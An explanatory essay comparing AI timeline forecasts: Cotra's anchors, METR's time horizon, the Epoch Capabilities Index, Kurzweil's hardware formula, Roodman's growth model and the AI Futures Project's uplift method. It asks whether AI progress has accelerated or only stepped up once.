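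Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from the AlexNet study, whose easy target made algorithms look less important than they were. She then lowered the rate further, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. She also warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. The lowest and highest rows of Cotra's table are 43 doublings apart, a gap that would take 36 years to cover at 1.2 doublings a year but less than 13 years at the measured rate.

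Astral Codex Ten also reports that John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer figures and got a date of 2030. This agrees with current expectations, but the agreement is less impressive because the date depends partly on a guess. Faster growth alone moved the model's date only to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He said this percentage was hard to ground in data.

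### Ten years of price-performance

If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years after 2025, as Cotra assumed, it will be 2^(10/2.5), or 16, times as high by 2035. If it doubles every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured, it will be 2^(10/1.7), or about 59, times as high. The formula in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives an increase of about 4,000 times, because its exponent of 10 rises from 16.7 in 2025 to 20.3 in 2035. How much hardware matters to a forecast also depends on what else is growing.

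Now suppose some AI system needs a million times as much effective compute as a fixed budget bought in 2025. All three rows below start from the same real level in 2025, so Kurzweil's formula supplies only the growth. The last three columns show when the system becomes affordable:

| Computing per dollar | Gain by 2035 | Algorithms don't improve | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Efficiency triples every year |
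|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 16 | 2075 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Doubles every 1.7 years | 59 | 2059 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Kurzweil's formula | 4,000 | 2041 | 2037 | 2032 |

The choice of hardware trend moves the date by 34 years if algorithms don't improve, but by only about three if their efficiency triples every year. At that rate, whether chips are accelerating matters little to the forecast, at least for a threshold this close.

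The threefold rate might not hold under a fixed budget, though, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that much of the gain appears only as training runs grow. The dates that assume no better algorithms all require a millionfold gain from hardware, far more than conventional chips seem able to provide.

### METR's time horizon

The inputs to AI could grow steadily while its abilities accelerate, so some forecasters extrapolate abilities directly. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The task length at which the chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. A one-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the AI may finish the same tasks in minutes.

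Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, though a correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. By the doubling-time test, this shortening is acceleration. It is hard to tell whether the acceleration has continued, because METR has too few long tasks to test the newest models properly and calls values above 16 hours unreliable. A further speed-up or a slowdown in 2026 could therefore go unseen.

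A one-time increase in the growth rate and a continuing acceleration look alike at first. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in a year and 512-fold in three. Now suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then grows about 10-fold in a year, which is hardly distinguishable from 8-fold given the noise in these tests. In three years it grows nearly four-million-fold, and after 40 months it becomes infinite.

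METR's time horizon is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no such length, so its horizon would be infinite even if its abilities were finite and had improved at a steady pace. The curve could therefore bend upwards because of how METR defines the measure. Doubling the horizon from one month to two also may not be as hard as doubling it from one hour to two, since planning a two-month project may require few skills that a one-month project doesn't.

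### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one scale, has no such built-in infinity. Its zero point is arbitrary, so acceleration has to be measured by changes in points gained per year rather than by percentage growth. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so steady exponential growth in compute appears as a straight line and faster-than-exponential growth as a steepening one.

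After the roughly 90% speed-up that Epoch AI found in April 2024, the best score rose about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI page, with data to September 2026, reports a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the rate of improvement increased once and then stayed roughly constant. Progress at one company may since have sped up again, if METR is right that Anthropic's scores have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025.

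Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the curve more formally, using four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. It compared eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted roughly the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

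For the three measures that showed acceleration, the best predictor was separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, which favours a step up in 2024. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted individual measures about as well, so the test doesn't rule out continuing acceleration. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of hardware data, and this record covers only a few years.

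The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a task companies haven't trained their models much for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real change. Still, the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

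### Which growth rate has to rise

Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045, dates he kept in his 2024 book. The 2029 date doesn't depend much on accelerating hardware, because a developer can spend far more than the $1,000 in his formula, but the 2045 date depends on it heavily. In his 2005 book, he predicted that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the computing people buy in a year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Reaching 10²⁶ from the level he reported for 2023 would take almost 40 more doublings. They would last until about 2076 at his own recent average of 1.34 years each, or until the 2120s at 2.5 years each. Kurzweil also expects AI to speed up research after 2029, so slower hardware progress doesn't rule out 2045, but the date would then depend mostly on that speedup.

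David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, models acceleration in the whole economy. It fits world output since 10,000 BCE with a growth rate that rises as output rises, plus random shocks. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman saw this as a sign that growth might be less stable than recent history suggests, not as a literal prediction of infinite output.

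His model fits long-run history better than recent growth. In his fit, the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of output. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have grown about 7% in 2019, but world output grew by less than 3%. A large technological change could put the economy back on the curve, but the model contains no information about whether AI is that change.

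The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a more specific milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

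The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, so they depended on how fast its doubling time would shrink. In its next update, the group called this a huge weakness, because people disagree strongly about how fast the doubling time will shrink and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

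If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall only to 18 months. The starting uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. Much of the evidence for higher values comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The forecasters found the agreement encouraging but admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen parameters to fit their existing views. One of them, Brendan, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

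Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) has the same expectation over a shorter period. Its author had thought AI progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up further AI research.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that companies could cheaply improve reasoning models by scaling up the training behind them while this training used a tiny share of their computing. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase would add far more to the total cost. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that unless AI produces dramatic economic growth, investment will have to slow and progress may again depend heavily on hardware, which improves more slowly.

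If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, how much the growth of effective compute slowed would depend on algorithms. If price-performance kept rising 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months instead of every three and a half. The slowdown would be much sharper if efficiency gains also faded once training budgets stopped growing.

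The longest forecasts here come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%, and the median date, if it arrives by then, was 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's first milestone requires only programming, so the different targets explain part of the twenty-year gap.

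A panel's median date doesn't show what growth rate its members had in mind. The 2022 tournament gives some indication for superforecasters, whose inputs had hardware and spending growing far more slowly than Cotra's did. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
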